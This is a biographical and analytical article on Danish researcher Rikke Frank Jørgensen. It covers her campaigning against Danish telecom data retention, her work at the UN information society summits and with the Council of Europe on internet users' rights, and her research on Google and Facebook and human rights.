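# Rikke Frank Jørgensen: career and research on human rights and digital technology

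## Education, government work and Digital Rights Denmark, 1991–2006

Rikke Frank Jørgensen is a Danish researcher who studies how digital technology affects human rights, especially privacy and freedom of expression. She has worked at the Danish Institute for Human Rights in Copenhagen since 2001, first as an adviser and later as a senior researcher. Before that, she worked in government ministries for about five years, mostly on IT policy. In 2000 she co-founded Digital Rights Denmark, a campaign group for civil rights online.

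The Institute (Institut for Menneskerettigheder) is Denmark's national human rights institution. Parliament created it in 1987 as the Danish Centre for Human Rights. It is publicly funded, but the government does not direct it, and its work includes telling ministries where their laws may breach human rights. It also does research, teaches, runs programmes abroad and acts as an official equality body for race, ethnicity, gender and disability.

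Much of Jørgensen's work starts from the fact that human rights law binds states. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. It forbids "interference by a public authority" unless the law provides for it and a democratic society needs it, for instance to protect national security or prevent crime. A phone company is not a public authority. If it builds a file on a customer for its own profit, the customer cannot take the company to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints only against states. The customer can argue there that the state did too little to protect them, because it had no law against such files, or no regulator or court able to enforce one. Lawyers call a state's duty to protect people against others, including companies, a positive obligation. It is looser than the duty not to interfere, because states have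 a good deal of choice in how they protect people.

Since 2007, Denmark has required phone companies to keep records so that the police can request them later. Jørgensen was writing against this requirement while the Ministry of Justice was still drafting it. Because the state orders the companies to keep the records, the interference is the state's own and Article 8 applies directly.

### From information science to human rights

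Jørgensen studied digital humanities and information science before she studied law. Her *Curriculum Vitae*, published by the Institute, begins with a two-year programme in digital humanities at Aalborg University (1991) and a master's degree in information science from Aarhus University (1995). She then joined the Ministry of Research and Information Technology as a special adviser on IT policy. In 1999 she moved to the Ministry of Economics and Business Affairs, where she worked on IT and organisational strategy until 2000. A biographical note from Vecam (2006) instead places her at the research ministry for the whole period, working on the social impacts of information technology.

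In 2001 she completed the European Master in Human Rights and Democratization at Padua University, specialising in the internet and freedom of expression, and started at the Institute as a special adviser. During her first years there she advised the Danish delegation to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit on internet policy. She completed a PhD in communication and IT at Roskilde University in 2012.

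### Digital Rights Denmark and EDRi

Jørgensen chaired Digital Rights from its founding in 2000 until 2003, according to Vecam, and her CV lists her as chairman or board member up to 2010. Her published biographies give no motive for starting the group, but it predates the attacks of 11 September 2001, so it cannot have begun as a reaction to the anti-terror laws it later opposed.

In June 2002 Digital Rights and nine other groups from seven EU countries founded European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network based in Brussels. Their joint press release, *European Digital Rights launches* (2002), is the closest thing to a statement of Digital Rights' purpose. In it they explained that more and more rules on the internet, privacy and interception now came from the EU, that governments had been passing threatening rules faster since 11 September, and that national groups working alone could not keep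 up. The concerns they listed included data retention, telephone interception, the cybercrime treaty, the filtering of web content, procedures for taking websites down, and limits on the fair use of copyrighted material.

Jørgensen's own part in founding EDRi is harder to establish. A speaker's biography from the Chaos Computer Club, the German hackers' association, calls her a co-founder, while Vecam describes her as "involved in the founding". *European Digital Rights founding meeting* (2002), a set of notes by Mikko Välimäki, who attended for the Finnish group EFFi, lists Tanja Krabbe as the Danish representative and does not list Jørgensen among those present. Krabbe came only on the Sunday, after the others had signed the statutes on Saturday night. But the preparations had taken more than a year, over a mailing list and several meetings, and Jørgensen chaired one of the ten founding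 groups throughout, so "co-founder" is fair in that sense.

The sources also give conflicting dates for Jørgensen's time on EDRi's board and for the network's founding. Her CV lists her board term as 2004 to 2006, while her staff profile at the Institute extends it to 2008. An anniversary article by EDRi dates the network's formal establishment to June 2003. This may be because, according to Välimäki's notes, Belgian law let only natural persons found an association, so the groups needed another founding meeting. They elected a temporary board in Berlin to file the papers.

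### What the campaigners opposed

Telephone networks generate a record of who called whom, when, for how long and through which mast. Data retention laws oblige companies to keep such records for a fixed period, for every customer, in case the police later need them. What people say in their calls and messages is not stored. That is less reassuring than it sounds. As the Institute explains in *Logning af teledata i et menneskeretligt perspektiv* (2023), a paper on retention and human rights, the Court of Justice of the European Union has found that the records reveal a person's habits, movements and social circle, and that profiles drawn from them can be as sensitive as the content itself. (This court, "the EU court" below, interprets EU law and is separate from the European Court of Human Rights.)

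Denmark legislated early on data retention. In May 2002, parliament passed an anti-terror act, dated 6 June, that required telephone and internet companies to store traffic data for a year and left the details to a ministerial order. The ministry did not issue the order until September 2006, and it took effect on 15 September 2007. Jørgensen reported on the drafting for EDRi, signing her articles as a contributor from Digital Rights.

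The ministry's first draft, of March 2004, would have required internet providers to log who e-mailed whom, incoming and outgoing IP requests (the network addresses with which a computer exchanges data) and the address of every visitor to a chatroom, as she described in *Danish decree on data retention heavily criticised* (2004). Mobile companies would have had to store location data for every call, including failed ones.

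Internet providers, housing cooperatives and campaign groups attacked the draft when the ministry asked for comments in May. They called it disproportionate, because it made private firms stockpile personal information on a huge scale. They also called it inconsistent, because it exempted libraries and universities, where anyone could go to avoid the log. The two complaints reinforce each other, because closing the loopholes would have made the stockpile bigger, while leaving them open put the burden on ordinary users and let careful criminals avoid the log. Small networks also worried about the cost. Bryggenet, a housing network run by volunteers, faced spending up to 100,000 kroner on new equipment, the local paper reported in *Terrorlov kræver investeringer* (2003).

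The ministry called a meeting that September and agreed to set up a working group with industry representatives. Officials indicated that the order would probably no longer cover chatrooms. Jørgensen wrote in *Meeting on Danish data retention draft* (2004) that the critics won no concessions on proportionality, discrimination or cost.

A narrower draft followed in July 2006. It exempted libraries, universities and housing associations with fewer than 100 units, and no longer required companies to buy new equipment. The retention period stayed at one year. Jørgensen pointed out in *Draft Administrative Order on data retention in Denmark* (2006) that the draft was more invasive than the EU's new rules because it covered internet sessions, including each connection's sending and receiving addresses, port numbers, and start and end times. A provider that could not log every session could instead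 record one in every 500 data packets leaving its network, and the industry expected to do that. She expected little opposition, because the ministry had accepted many of the industry's earlier points and many people had thought the cause lost since the act of 2002. That December she was on the programme of the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Berlin, for a "Data Retention Update".

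The EU rules were the Data Retention Directive of 2006, which required telephone and internet traffic data to be stored for between six months and two years. The EU's heads of government had called for common legislation after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, and the Danish government told Folketinget, the Danish parliament, in a memorandum that Denmark would support the directive. According to a post on the mailing list Politech, EDRi's 15 member groups had opposed an earlier plan for 12 to 36 months of storage in a joint answer with Privacy International.

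### The state's case and the courts

The argument for storing everyone's records is that nobody knows in advance whose will matter, and the police cannot recover records that no company kept. The argument also applies to crimes other than terrorism. After a later court ruling restricted police access, the justice minister told Folketinget that investigators had lost material in murder, rape and gang crime cases. The Institute, a critic of the Danish rules, accepts that retained data can help in serious investigations.

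There is little evidence of how much data retention helps. Jesper Lund, who chairs the Danish campaign group IT-Pol, wrote in *The new Danish data retention law* that since 2007 the government had offered only anecdotes. These usually did not distinguish records that companies kept because of the law from records they would have kept anyway for business reasons. Lund is a party to the debate, but his point about method is sound. A case solved with phone records does not show that the state needed to store the whole population's records.

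On 8 April 2014 the EU court declared the directive invalid in a case brought by Digital Rights Ireland, which is separate from the Danish group. According to the American campaign group EFF, the directive lacked safeguards limiting what governments could collect and see. The court has held ever since that storing everyone's data to fight crime goes beyond what is strictly necessary, which was essentially the Danish critics' first objection in 2004.

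Denmark changed very little in response. In June 2014 it repealed the logging of internet sessions, which Jørgensen had singled out eight years earlier, but kept the logging of telephone records. According to Lund, the official reason for the repeal was that the police had been unable to use the mass of data. After a second EU judgment in 2016, the government conceded in March 2017 that its rules broke EU law, then postponed the revision five times. In the University of Copenhagen's *The unlawful law* (2021), Hanne Marie Motzfeldt, a scholar of data protection law, guessed that the reason was cost, because someone had once estimated that the necessary changes would cost around a billion kroner.

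A new law finally became possible in 2020, when the EU court partly relaxed its position. It accepted that a state may order general retention for a limited time when it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". For serious crime, a state may order retention only for particular people or places. Police may use stored data only for the purpose that justified storing it or for a more important one, so they cannot use records kept for national security in an ordinary murder case.

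The Danish act that took effect on 30 March 2022 tried to preserve the old system by allowing general data retention on national security grounds and letting the police also use the data against serious crime. The government warned of a "substantial litigation risk" in its notes to the bill. Six days after the act took effect, the EU court rejected this use of the data in an Irish case, and the ministry had to turn to targeted retention. At first the ministry applied the existing wording as the judgment required. A bill to bring the wording into line came before parliament in its 2023–24 session, according to the parliamentary record, Folketingstidende.

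The police divide the country into squares of three kilometres by three and target any square where the number of reported serious crimes, or of residents convicted of them, is more than one and a half times the national average. These counts aren't adjusted for population, so a densely populated district can qualify even if it has less crime per head than average. The Institute cites a preliminary police estimate that the scheme covers at least 9 percent of Denmark's land and the homes of 65 percent of its people.

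Attempts to have the courts strike down the whole of the old Logging Order failed on procedural grounds. The Association Against Illegal Surveillance, formed for this purpose, sued the justice minister in 2018. According to the Danish Supreme Court's *No basis for finding the Logging Order to be invalid* (2022), Danish courts can refuse to apply the order in a specific dispute but will not declare it void for everyone. The association then went to the European Court of Human Rights, where the government did not contest that parts of the pre-2022 rules had broken EU law. In *Association Against Illegal Surveillance v. Denmark* (2024), the judges unanimously declared the case inadmissible because the association could have sued in Denmark over the storage of its own or its members' data and had not done so. They therefore did not decide whether Danish data retention violates Article 8.

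In 2026 Denmark still requires companies to store everyone's telephone records. The current order on general and indiscriminate retention, *Bekendtgørelse om generel og udifferentieret registrering af trafikdata*, runs from 30 March 2026 to 29 March 2027. Companies must keep for a year both numbers for each call or text, the subscribers' names and addresses, the time, the handset's identity and the masts' locations. The order exempts housing associations with fewer than 100 units, the same threshold as in the draft Jørgensen described in 2006.

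To justify the order, the ministry cites a terrorist threat at level four of five, Russian espionage and sabotage, and Iranian threats to dissidents and to Jewish and Israeli targets. It also reports that police charged five people in terrorism cases in 2025, down from 42 in 2021. The drop does not mean the threat is imaginary, but the Institute objected in 2023 that the intelligence services have rated the terrorist threat as serious since at least 2011. The EU court permits general retention as an exception and forbids it from becoming systematic. If the minister can renew the order every year on much the same assessment, the exception is hard to distinguish from a permanent rule.

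The law may still move towards the Danish position. Most EU governments want new common rules on data retention, according to a note that Denmark circulated in November 2025 while it held the EU Council presidency (reported by Agence Europe). The European Commission was preparing such rules in 2026. It had planned to finish an impact assessment in the first quarter and thought a legislative proposal could follow by the end of June, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026).

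## Work on UN and Council of Europe internet policy, 2003–2015

While the Danish ministry was drafting its data retention order, Jørgensen was also working on the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). Participants there argued about a private organisation that managed the internet's names and addresses worldwide, and it was less clear who was accountable for people's rights.

The UN held the summit in two parts, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Governments negotiated most of the texts beforehand at preparatory meetings. Jørgensen was an adviser in the Danish government delegation, and the Chaos Computer Club describes her as a representative of civil society there. She was also co-coordinator of the Human Rights Caucus, a coalition that lobbied the governments. *Human rights: The missing link* (Jørgensen and Marzouki, 2005) reports that the caucus formed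 in July 2002 and had 63 member organisations by 2005. Meryem Marzouki, a French researcher and campaigner, worked with Jørgensen in the caucus and later sat on the same expert groups.

There is little sign that advising the Danish government while lobbying all governments made Jørgensen cautious. On the last day in Tunis, she shared a panel with Viviane Reding, the European commissioner for the information society. By her own account in EDRi's summit newsletter (2005), she told the meeting that EU institutions were more willing to defend human rights in other countries than to criticise their own laws, citing data retention, copyright and the transfer of airline passenger data. Denmark supported the data retention directive, so her criticism also applied to the government she was advising.

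### The caucus and ICANN

In the first phase, the caucus fought for the summit's declaration to mention the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments were still arguing about this in the last days before the Geneva meeting, but they eventually gave way. Jørgensen and Marzouki thought the victory showed how low the governments' ambitions were, because most had formally accepted human rights law long before. The summit's declaration did not mention international labour standards. It also called for regulation to "reflect national realities", whereas the caucus wanted regulation to follow the treaties that states had ratified. Governments also did not take up a proposal for an independent commission of experts to monitor human rights in the information society.

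The second phase turned to how the internet itself was run. Computers find websites using a master list, the root zone, which records who operates each top-level domain, such as .dk or .com. ICANN, a private non-profit in California, coordinated domain names and network addresses under a contract with the US government, which also had to authorise changes to the list.

Jørgensen read out the caucus's objections twice in 2005, in *Human Rights and Internet Governance* in February and in *Plenary intervention Prepcom3* on 28 September. She spoke for the caucus both times, so the statements may not reflect her own views in every detail.

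The argument starts from the fact that human rights protection depends on states. People whose own government fails them can turn to international bodies, such as the committees that oversee the UN's human rights treaties. ICANN did not fit into this system because it was a private party under contract to one government, had no legal duty to meet human rights standards, and offered citizens no redress if it fell short. Yet its decisions were not purely technical. For example, a rule about what domain name owners must publish about themselves also affects their privacy.

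A state's positive obligation to protect people against private bodies does not fill the gap very well. Denmark owed that duty to people in Denmark but had no authority over ICANN. That authority lay with the United States, which is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

The caucus therefore wanted a legal foundation for internet governance, with binding human rights standards and a way for citizens to complain. In February it also asked for regular assessments of the governing bodies' decisions, and insisted that states remained responsible for making those bodies comply. It opposed bringing every internet-related issue under the new arrangements. Privacy, discrimination and illegal content already came under human rights law, and the caucus feared that moving them into a separate negotiation would create a "lawless zone".

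The statements are weaker on the remedy than on the problem. They do not name a court or other body that would hear complaints against ICANN. More government control could also have harmed human rights as well as protected them, since Tunisia, the host of the second phase, was imprisoning people for their opinions. The caucus partly met this objection by asking that intergovernmental bodies meet the same standards as private ones, but governments would still have had to write and enforce those standards.

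### What Tunis adopted

The caucus proposed adding one sentence to paragraph 52 of the negotiating text. The sentence would have committed governments to giving the future system specific means of securing respect for human rights and enforcing human rights law. The commitment would have covered bodies run by governments, companies or both.

The sentence did not make it into the text. In WSIS's *Chapter Three* (2005), the chair's draft of 23 September, paragraph 52 urged that measures against cybercrime and spam should not violate freedom of expression. By 30 September, two days after Jørgensen's speech, negotiators had agreed on a new version of this paragraph, although other parts of the chapter, including those on the root zone, were still open. In the revised *Chapter Three*, such measures "must protect and respect" both privacy and freedom of expression, and that wording became paragraph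 42 of the final Tunis Agenda. According to EDRi's *Report on WSIS PrepCom III* (2005), the caucus and a civil society working group on privacy had both made statements about privacy at the meeting. These may have helped to bring about the change. The paragraph limits security measures but does not give anyone a remedy against ICANN.

ICANN's position did not change. In late September the EU had proposed involving other governments in the policies for allocating addresses and changing the root zone, while the US defended the existing system. In the Tunis Agenda, governments recognised that the existing arrangements had "worked effectively" and promised to cooperate more with each other on public policy. They also created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly meeting with "no oversight function" and no power to make binding decisions.

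Civil society groups had been asking for such a forum since 2003 and welcomed it. In *Much more could have been achieved* (2005), WSIS Civil Society nevertheless concluded that the summit had failed to define any mechanism for protecting human rights, which is a fair reading of the text. The group also complained that the paragraph on prosecuting cybercrime, paragraph 40, did not mention freedom of expression or privacy. That is true, but paragraph 42 requires measures against cybercrime to respect both.

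The caucus had decided against boycotting Tunis, reasoning that the summit's importance to the Tunisian government gave critics some leverage. The authorities stopped a planned Citizens' Summit anyway. The hotel cancelled the rooms at the last minute, citing "urgent renovation works", and on 14 November plain-clothes police kept campaigners from holding a planning meeting at the German cultural institute. Two days later more than 150 journalists, delegates and campaigners crowded into the offices of the Tunisian Human Rights League for a press conference about the cancellation. Jørgensen said that by coming they had "made the summit a reality". The caucus had hoped for measurable improvements in Tunisia but mostly got publicity. On the closing day Marzouki asked the media and governments to keep watching the country after the delegates left.

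### The Charter and the dispute over new rights

A conference in Copenhagen in February 2006 made a milder version of the caucus's demand. It recommended testing internet governance bodies for human rights compliance, perhaps through a study initiated by the IGF, as Jørgensen and Johnsen reported in *Recommendations* (2006). The IGF makes no decisions, so people who wanted results formed their own working groups, called dynamic coalitions. One group called itself the Internet Bill of Rights coalition. Campaigners at WSIS had already disagreed about whether new human rights were needed for the internet, and the coalition's name raised the question again.

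At WSIS a campaign called Communication Rights in the Information Society had proposed a "right to communicate", partly because it was worried about concentrated media ownership. The French broadcaster Jean d'Arcy had first suggested such a right in the late 1960s, when satellites were new. In the 1970s the idea became part of a cold war dispute at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, which the US and Britain eventually left. The Human Rights Caucus shared the campaign's worries but thought that the existing rights to free expression, culture and privacy would address them if governments enforced those rights. By the end of 2003 the campaign had come to agree.

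The question came up again at the 2008 IGF in Hyderabad. *Rights and Internet Governance*, a set of workshop notes from the Internet Rights and Principles Coalition, records general agreement that the IGF should not create new rights. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss official, warned that a newly negotiated bill of rights might give people weaker rights than they already had, because the 1948 declaration came out of an unusual moment in history. Stefano Rodotà also opposed rewriting the declaration, but he did not think interpretation could solve everything, because some ideas, such as the internet as a commons, did not fit the old framework. He recalled that people had made the same objection to the EU's charter of rights, which was not yet binding but was already changing how institutions read existing rights.

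After Hyderabad, the coalition merged with another and dropped "bill of rights" from its name. From 2009 it drafted the Charter of Human Rights and Principles for the Internet, whose first version came out at the end of 2010. The IRP Coalition lists Jørgensen and Marzouki among the six experts who worked on version 1.1 with its editor, Dixie Hawtin. Some of the experts had worked together before, on a book that Jørgensen edited in 2006.

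The Charter explains what the rights in the Universal Declaration mean online. Its 23 clauses cover health, education and gender equality as well as expression and privacy. It starts with a right to access the internet, which it justifies on the grounds that people need access to enjoy other rights. The drafters also wanted to protect parts of the internet's technical design, which no human rights treaty mentions, and they presented these as principles rather than rights. This distinction avoided a problem in an earlier charter from the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of campaign groups, which proclaimed a "right to open architecture" without defining it or explaining how it followed from human rights law.

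### The Council of Europe's guide

The Charter has no legal force of its own, but it soon contributed to the work of the Council of Europe, the intergovernmental organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2012 the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, set up a committee of experts on the rights of internet users to compile users' existing rights and explain what they could do about violations.

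Marzouki told the Charter coalition in *New CoE group of experts on "Rights of Internet Users"* (2012) that the budget allowed for 13 experts, at least seven of them representing member states. She had proposed independent candidates, hoping to include people from the coalition. Four of the 13 members listed in the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2013) had worked on the Charter: Jørgensen, Marzouki, Hawtin and the Austrian law professor Wolfgang Benedek. Schneider, who had argued in Hyderabad against a new bill of rights, was vice-chair. The other members included a Russian professor and officials from Sweden, Albania and Turkey. Facebook sent a representative to the meeting in March 2013.

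The committee's mandate from the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, required it to restate existing rights. Jan Kleijssen, a senior Council official, repeated this instruction at the March meeting, and the chair, Michael Kogler of Austria, repeated it when members discussed a chapter on users' property rights in the content they produce.

However, it is not always clear what an existing right covers. Someone suggested including a principle of anonymity, and several members, including Kogler, questioned whether anonymity was a human right of internet users at all. The Convention does not list it, but one can argue that freedom of expression already covers it, because people who fear reprisals may be unable to speak freely under their own names. The report of the meeting records no agreement.

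Members also disagreed about the draft, parts of which some found long and legalistic, especially the chapters on free expression and data protection. Everyone wanted plain language, but the text also had to distinguish standards that bind states from those that do not, and identify the source of each safeguard. Jan Malinowski, another Council official, suggested making the draft part of a recommendation to governments, with an explanatory memorandum for the detail and short captions or boxes for users.

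The Committee of Ministers adopted the *Guide to human rights for Internet users* in 2014 as an annex to a recommendation. In *Internet Governance and the Reshaping of Global Human Rights Legacy at WSIS+10*, Jørgensen and Marzouki (2015) write that the guide relies heavily on the Charter. Its first section covers internet access alongside non-discrimination, but not as a right in itself. At about the same time, the Council's Parliamentary Assembly called on states to recognise a fundamental right to internet access. Jørgensen and Marzouki attribute the difference to governments' reluctance to define new rights in a recommendation from the ministers, which commits them to more than an Assembly resolution does.

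The guide is not binding, so a user cannot win a case just by showing that a state or company ignored it. The user would have to rely on the Convention or national law, which apply with or without the guide. People can use the guide to learn which rights they have and where to complain. Neither the Charter's list of experts nor the committee's report shows who wrote which passage, so Jørgensen's contribution to the two texts is unknown.

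### Taking stock in Brazil, 2015

Jørgensen and Marzouki presented their 2015 paper at an academic symposium in João Pessoa, Brazil, in the same week as the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). They had argued against new rights for more than a decade, and the paper explains their reasons most fully.

One of its two main cases is the proposed right to internet access. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, had argued in 2012 that technology is a means to rights and should not be a right itself. Supporters replied that people now need the internet to exercise many other rights. Jørgensen and Marzouki accept that access matters this much but think existing law can deal with it. Freedom of expression already forbids states to interfere with people's means of communication and obliges them to promote access. Human rights conventions are "living instruments", which courts and states are supposed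 to apply to new conditions. If governments reopened the conventions in today's political climate, they might well weaken them.

This position is sensible, but a duty to promote access gives people without a connection little they can demand. As the authors acknowledge, international law contains no human right to be given internet access. They also worry about who else might use the language of rights. Mark Zuckerberg called connectivity a human right when he presented Facebook's internet.org project, which gave people in poorer countries access to a selection of services with Facebook as the gatekeeper.

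The paper's other case is the "right to be forgotten". In May 2014 the EU court ruled that a Spanish man could have information about his insolvency removed from Google's results for his name. The paper uses the case to show that new rights create conflicts with old ones, here with freedom of expression. The example is awkward because the paper also reports the view that the ruling merely applied existing data protection law. Its objection to how the right works in practice is stronger. Google has to decide which requests to grant, so a private company with no public mandate determines what the public can easily find. The paper also notes that Google was already removing links over copyright, and that this had caused much less concern about free speech.

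They conclude from these cases that discussion of human rights online has been moving away from the duties of states and towards voluntary initiatives by companies. They also see a growing focus on privacy and freedom of expression that draws attention away from economic, social and cultural rights, such as those to education and an adequate standard of living. The paper does not measure either trend, and two cases are not enough to establish them. Two of the four UN resolutions it lists are specifically about privacy, which fits the second claim.

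Jørgensen repeated the point about neglected rights that week in the Institute's *The internet of the future should support human rights*, and said that a vision for the internet had to rest on the full set of human rights. She had already made the point in 2005, when she and Marzouki wrote that many campaign groups, especially from northern countries, thought only of civil and political rights, while others wanted to put development ahead of human rights. The point has since gained some support at the UN. A draft for the 20-year review of WSIS named economic, social and cultural rights alongside civil and political ones, according to a statement by the Global Digital Rights Coalition for WSIS, Global Digital Justice Forum and NCSG (2025).

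She also said in Brazil that policymakers should pay more attention to companies. She cited a new ranking by the project Ranking Digital Rights of 16 large internet and telecommunications firms, none of which had passed.

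## Books and studies on the internet and platforms, 2006–2020

In 2006, the year after the Tunis summit, MIT Press published *Human Rights in the Global Information Society*, which Jørgensen edited. Jørgensen (2011) explained in her PhD thesis, *Framing the Net*, that each contributor examined how digital technology could support or undermine one human right. This structure suited her view that the internet needed no new rights, because it showed readers how far the existing ones applied.

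Jørgensen's thesis is about the different ways people understand the internet. In policy meetings she had noticed that some participants applied media law to it, while others saw a privately owned global network, a place for political debate or a set of online communities. She had first planned to study the internet only as a public sphere, meaning a space outside the state where citizens discuss common concerns, but after some months of reading she decided that this covered too little of the debate. She submitted the thesis in September 2011, and Edward Elgar published the book version in 2013.

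### Four ways of seeing the internet

Jørgensen built her four "metaphors" for the internet from academic literature and from arguments at WSIS and the IGF. As infrastructure, the internet is a network that should carry everyone's traffic without discrimination. As a public sphere, it is a place for political life. As a medium, it resembles the press and broadcasting, except that anyone can publish. As culture, it consists of communities that make and share things together.

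Jørgensen deals with website blocking mainly under her definition of the internet as a medium. Her other definitions would also fit a case in which a government wants internet providers to block a website that carries political commentary alongside pirated films, some of them violent.

If the internet is infrastructure, the provider resembles a postal service, and blocking a site is like refusing to deliver some of the post. The dispute is then about equal access to a network everyone needs, and about the unrelated sites that a crude block also cuts off because they share an address with the target. If the internet is a public sphere, the commentary matters most. Blocking it restricts political speech, so the state needs a legal basis, a legitimate aim and a good reason why nothing milder would work. Blocking the whole site to stop access to the films would probably fail that test.

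Blocking is easiest to defend if the internet is a medium. Countries already set age limits for films, so the question is which material harms children and who should classify it. From the cultural point of view, the main issue is the pirated films, and people's right to take part in cultural life must be weighed against copyright holders' interests. Two American bills of 2011, SOPA and PIPA, led to such a dispute. According to ScienceNordic's *Double standards for the internet hurt users*, critics objected that the bills gave private businesses the right to block and remove material that users had posted without holding the copyright.

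The imaginary website is all of these things at once, and Jørgensen does not treat the views as mutually exclusive. She told ScienceNordic that the trouble starts when people mix them up without noticing. Her example was politicians who praise the internet's importance for democracy while proposing laws that restrict its users. But such politicians may not be confused. A minister who supports dissidents abroad and wants phone records at home may understand the internet well and put policing first. The four views help sort arguments, but her two case studies were not designed to show that a way of talking about the internet changed a law. That would require following particular laws and ruling out other causes.

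Jørgensen acknowledges that her list depends on where she collected the arguments. At the World Economic Forum, she writes, she might have found a fifth view, "the Net as Business". She did cover commercial questions under the other four, and Aarhus University's *New book*, which announced the 2013 version, names the role of private companies as one of the book's most important themes. She objected in particular to the word "self-regulation", which normally means that an industry regulates itself, because internet companies were being asked to police their users and carry out political decisions with little supervision. In the Institute's *New book examines the pitfalls of the internet*, she called for a review of existing internet rules against human rights standards, a larger role for human rights institutions and more attention to the technology industry.

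### Uganda and Wikipedia

The case studies apply two of the views to groups that used the internet for social change. For the public sphere, Jørgensen chose the Women of Uganda Network (WOUGNET), which had made the internet a priority since 2000. She spent two weeks with the network in September 2007, working from its Kampala office, visiting a rural project in Apac in the north, and holding 28 interviews. For culture, she chose the German Wikipedia. She interviewed six people from its Berlin community in 2007 and 2009, and one member of Wikipedia's advisory board. She also used the site's own pages and earlier research.

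In Uganda, Jørgensen asked about access, freedoms and the resources people need to take part in public life. She describes groups that worked from a physical base and combined the internet with older media. The Wikipedia study covers why people contribute, how editors work together and how the community makes and applies its rules. She describes the German Wikipedians as a loose community held together by the site.

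These studies show how organisers and experienced editors understood their work. Most of the people she interviewed in Uganda worked for WOUGNET or its partners. She also met a group of farmers in Apac, but the women spoke only Luo, and she found it hard to get detailed answers through an interpreter. She therefore says that her material cannot show whether the technology empowered anyone. In Berlin, people mostly referred her to men, so the study contains little evidence about why women took part or stayed away.

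### Interviews at Google and Facebook

Jørgensen's next large study was about the owners of the services most people used online, who wrote the rules themselves, unlike Wikipedia, where volunteers could help write them. The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, already provided a standard for judging these owners. Under the principles, states must protect people against abuses by companies, companies should respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. A company should find out how its products and practices affect people's rights, reduce any harm and report on what it has done. The principles are not legally binding.

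In 2015 and 2016 Jørgensen interviewed 21 current and former employees, 13 from Google and eight from Facebook. Most worked on policy, and others included technical and legal staff, according to *Negotiating boundaries*, her paper on the study for an Oxford conference. She also analysed 20 public talks and visited the companies' headquarters in the United States and Dublin. Access was difficult because staff kept referring her back to a single contact, and she was not allowed to record the conversations.

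Jørgensen's chapter in *Human Rights in the Age of Platforms* (2019) organises the results around three stories that employees told about their companies. In the first, the company protects its users from governments. Everyone she asked about threats to human rights named governments, and nobody mentioned the company's own rules. "Takedown is not really a user concern," one Facebook employee told her. Yet government requests accounted for a small minority of removals. Most began when users flagged a post as breaking the company's rules, and Facebook users did this more than a million times a day. Google reported removing 92 million YouTube videos in 2015 for violating its terms of service.

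Both companies checked government demands against international human rights standards but did not apply those standards when enforcing their own rules. The same Facebook employee accepted that removals affected what people could say but did not think the company was deciding on freedom of expression: "We take decisions on a specific product."

The second story is about companies helping governments. In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a code of conduct with the European Commission, promising to review most valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. They would check a reported post against their own rules first and against national law only "where necessary". Jørgensen objects that this gives official approval to companies making decisions that belong to courts. Because a company can remove a post without ruling on whether it is legal, the user may never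 find out whether the law protected it, even when governments had asked for the policy behind the removal.

In the third story, privacy means control. Employees pointed to settings that let users decide who could see their information, and several saw no conflict between this control and a business that collects personal data to sell targeted advertising. One Facebook employee said there was no conflict "provided individual users are in control". The settings mainly governed what other users saw. People could turn off personalised advertisements, but they could opt out of the advertising model itself only by no longer using the service. Even careful users could not fully control what others saw, because friends with looser settings could tag them.

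Under the Guiding Principles, each company should examine all its effects on human rights, but Jørgensen found that Google and Facebook examined these effects only where governments interfered. Richard Allan of Facebook gave the companies' best defence in a 2014 lecture, when he said that his relationship with the company was "fundamentally different" from his relationship with the government. Facebook does lack the power to arrest people, but a company's responsibility under the Principles does not depend on its being as dangerous as a state.

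Some of this may reflect whom she interviewed. Many of her contacts dealt with public policy or with the Global Network Initiative, an industry body whose standards cover resisting improper government demands, so they could be expected to talk about governments. Jørgensen also says that the interviews added little to the companies' published policies and mainly showed how closely staff kept to them. The interviews are therefore good evidence of the companies' official positions, but they cannot show how often moderators removed lawful posts, whether they treated some groups worse than others, or what the ranking software did. Answering those questions would require internal records, samples of removed posts or tests of the systems.

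Ranking Digital Rights, the project she had cited in Brazil, scores companies on what they publish about their policies and practices. In its first index, in 2015, Google scored 65 percent and Facebook 41. By 2018 the project had found evidence that senior managers oversaw privacy and free expression at Facebook, but not at Google. It criticised both companies for their handling of users' complaints. The scores support Jørgensen's view that the companies told the public less about their own decisions than about government demands, though a company can publish a good policy and not follow it. A 2016 speaker's biography from re:publica, a digital conference in Berlin, says she was on the project's advisory board, so the index is not a fully independent check on her work.

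### *Human Rights in the Age of Platforms*

The contributors to the 2019 book met at the Institute in January 2017 to discuss their drafts. In her introduction, Jørgensen disputes the common claim that human rights apply online as they do offline. She argues that people can rely on their rights on a privately owned service only if the state has written those rights into laws that bind companies, or if the company chooses to respect them.

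The first part of the book is about datafication. Shoshana Zuboff, who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism", argues that companies use what they know about people to predict and shape their behaviour. Mikkel Flyverbom and Glen Whelan describe how platforms influence what people know about the world. Anja Bechmann warns that machine learning can make discrimination more systematic, and Jens-Erik Mai argues that controlling the flow of one's own data is no longer enough to protect privacy.

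In the part on platforms, Fernando Bermejo traces the history of online advertising. Jillian York and Ethan Zuckerman distinguish "hard control", over what people may publish, from "soft control", over what others are likely to see. Soft control is harder to challenge because readers cannot easily complain about a post that never appeared in their feed. Jørgensen's chapter on the interviews completes this part.

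The last part covers law. Agnès Callamard considers stronger self-regulation and an international legal framework for companies. Tarlach McGonagle examines how the Council of Europe and its court have dealt with internet companies. Joris van Hoboken asks why privacy law has not matched what platforms do, and Molly Land proposes a human rights approach to regulating them.

Jørgensen also wrote for Danish readers. According to the Institute, *Eksponeret* ("Exposed", 2018) is about how people's lives are exposed and their privacy challenged in Denmark and Europe. In *Private Governance of Freedom of Expression on Social Media Platforms* (2020), Jørgensen and her colleague Lumi Zuleta returned to the EU's content rules. They criticize companies for governing speech without human rights safeguards and EU policies for encouraging them to do so.

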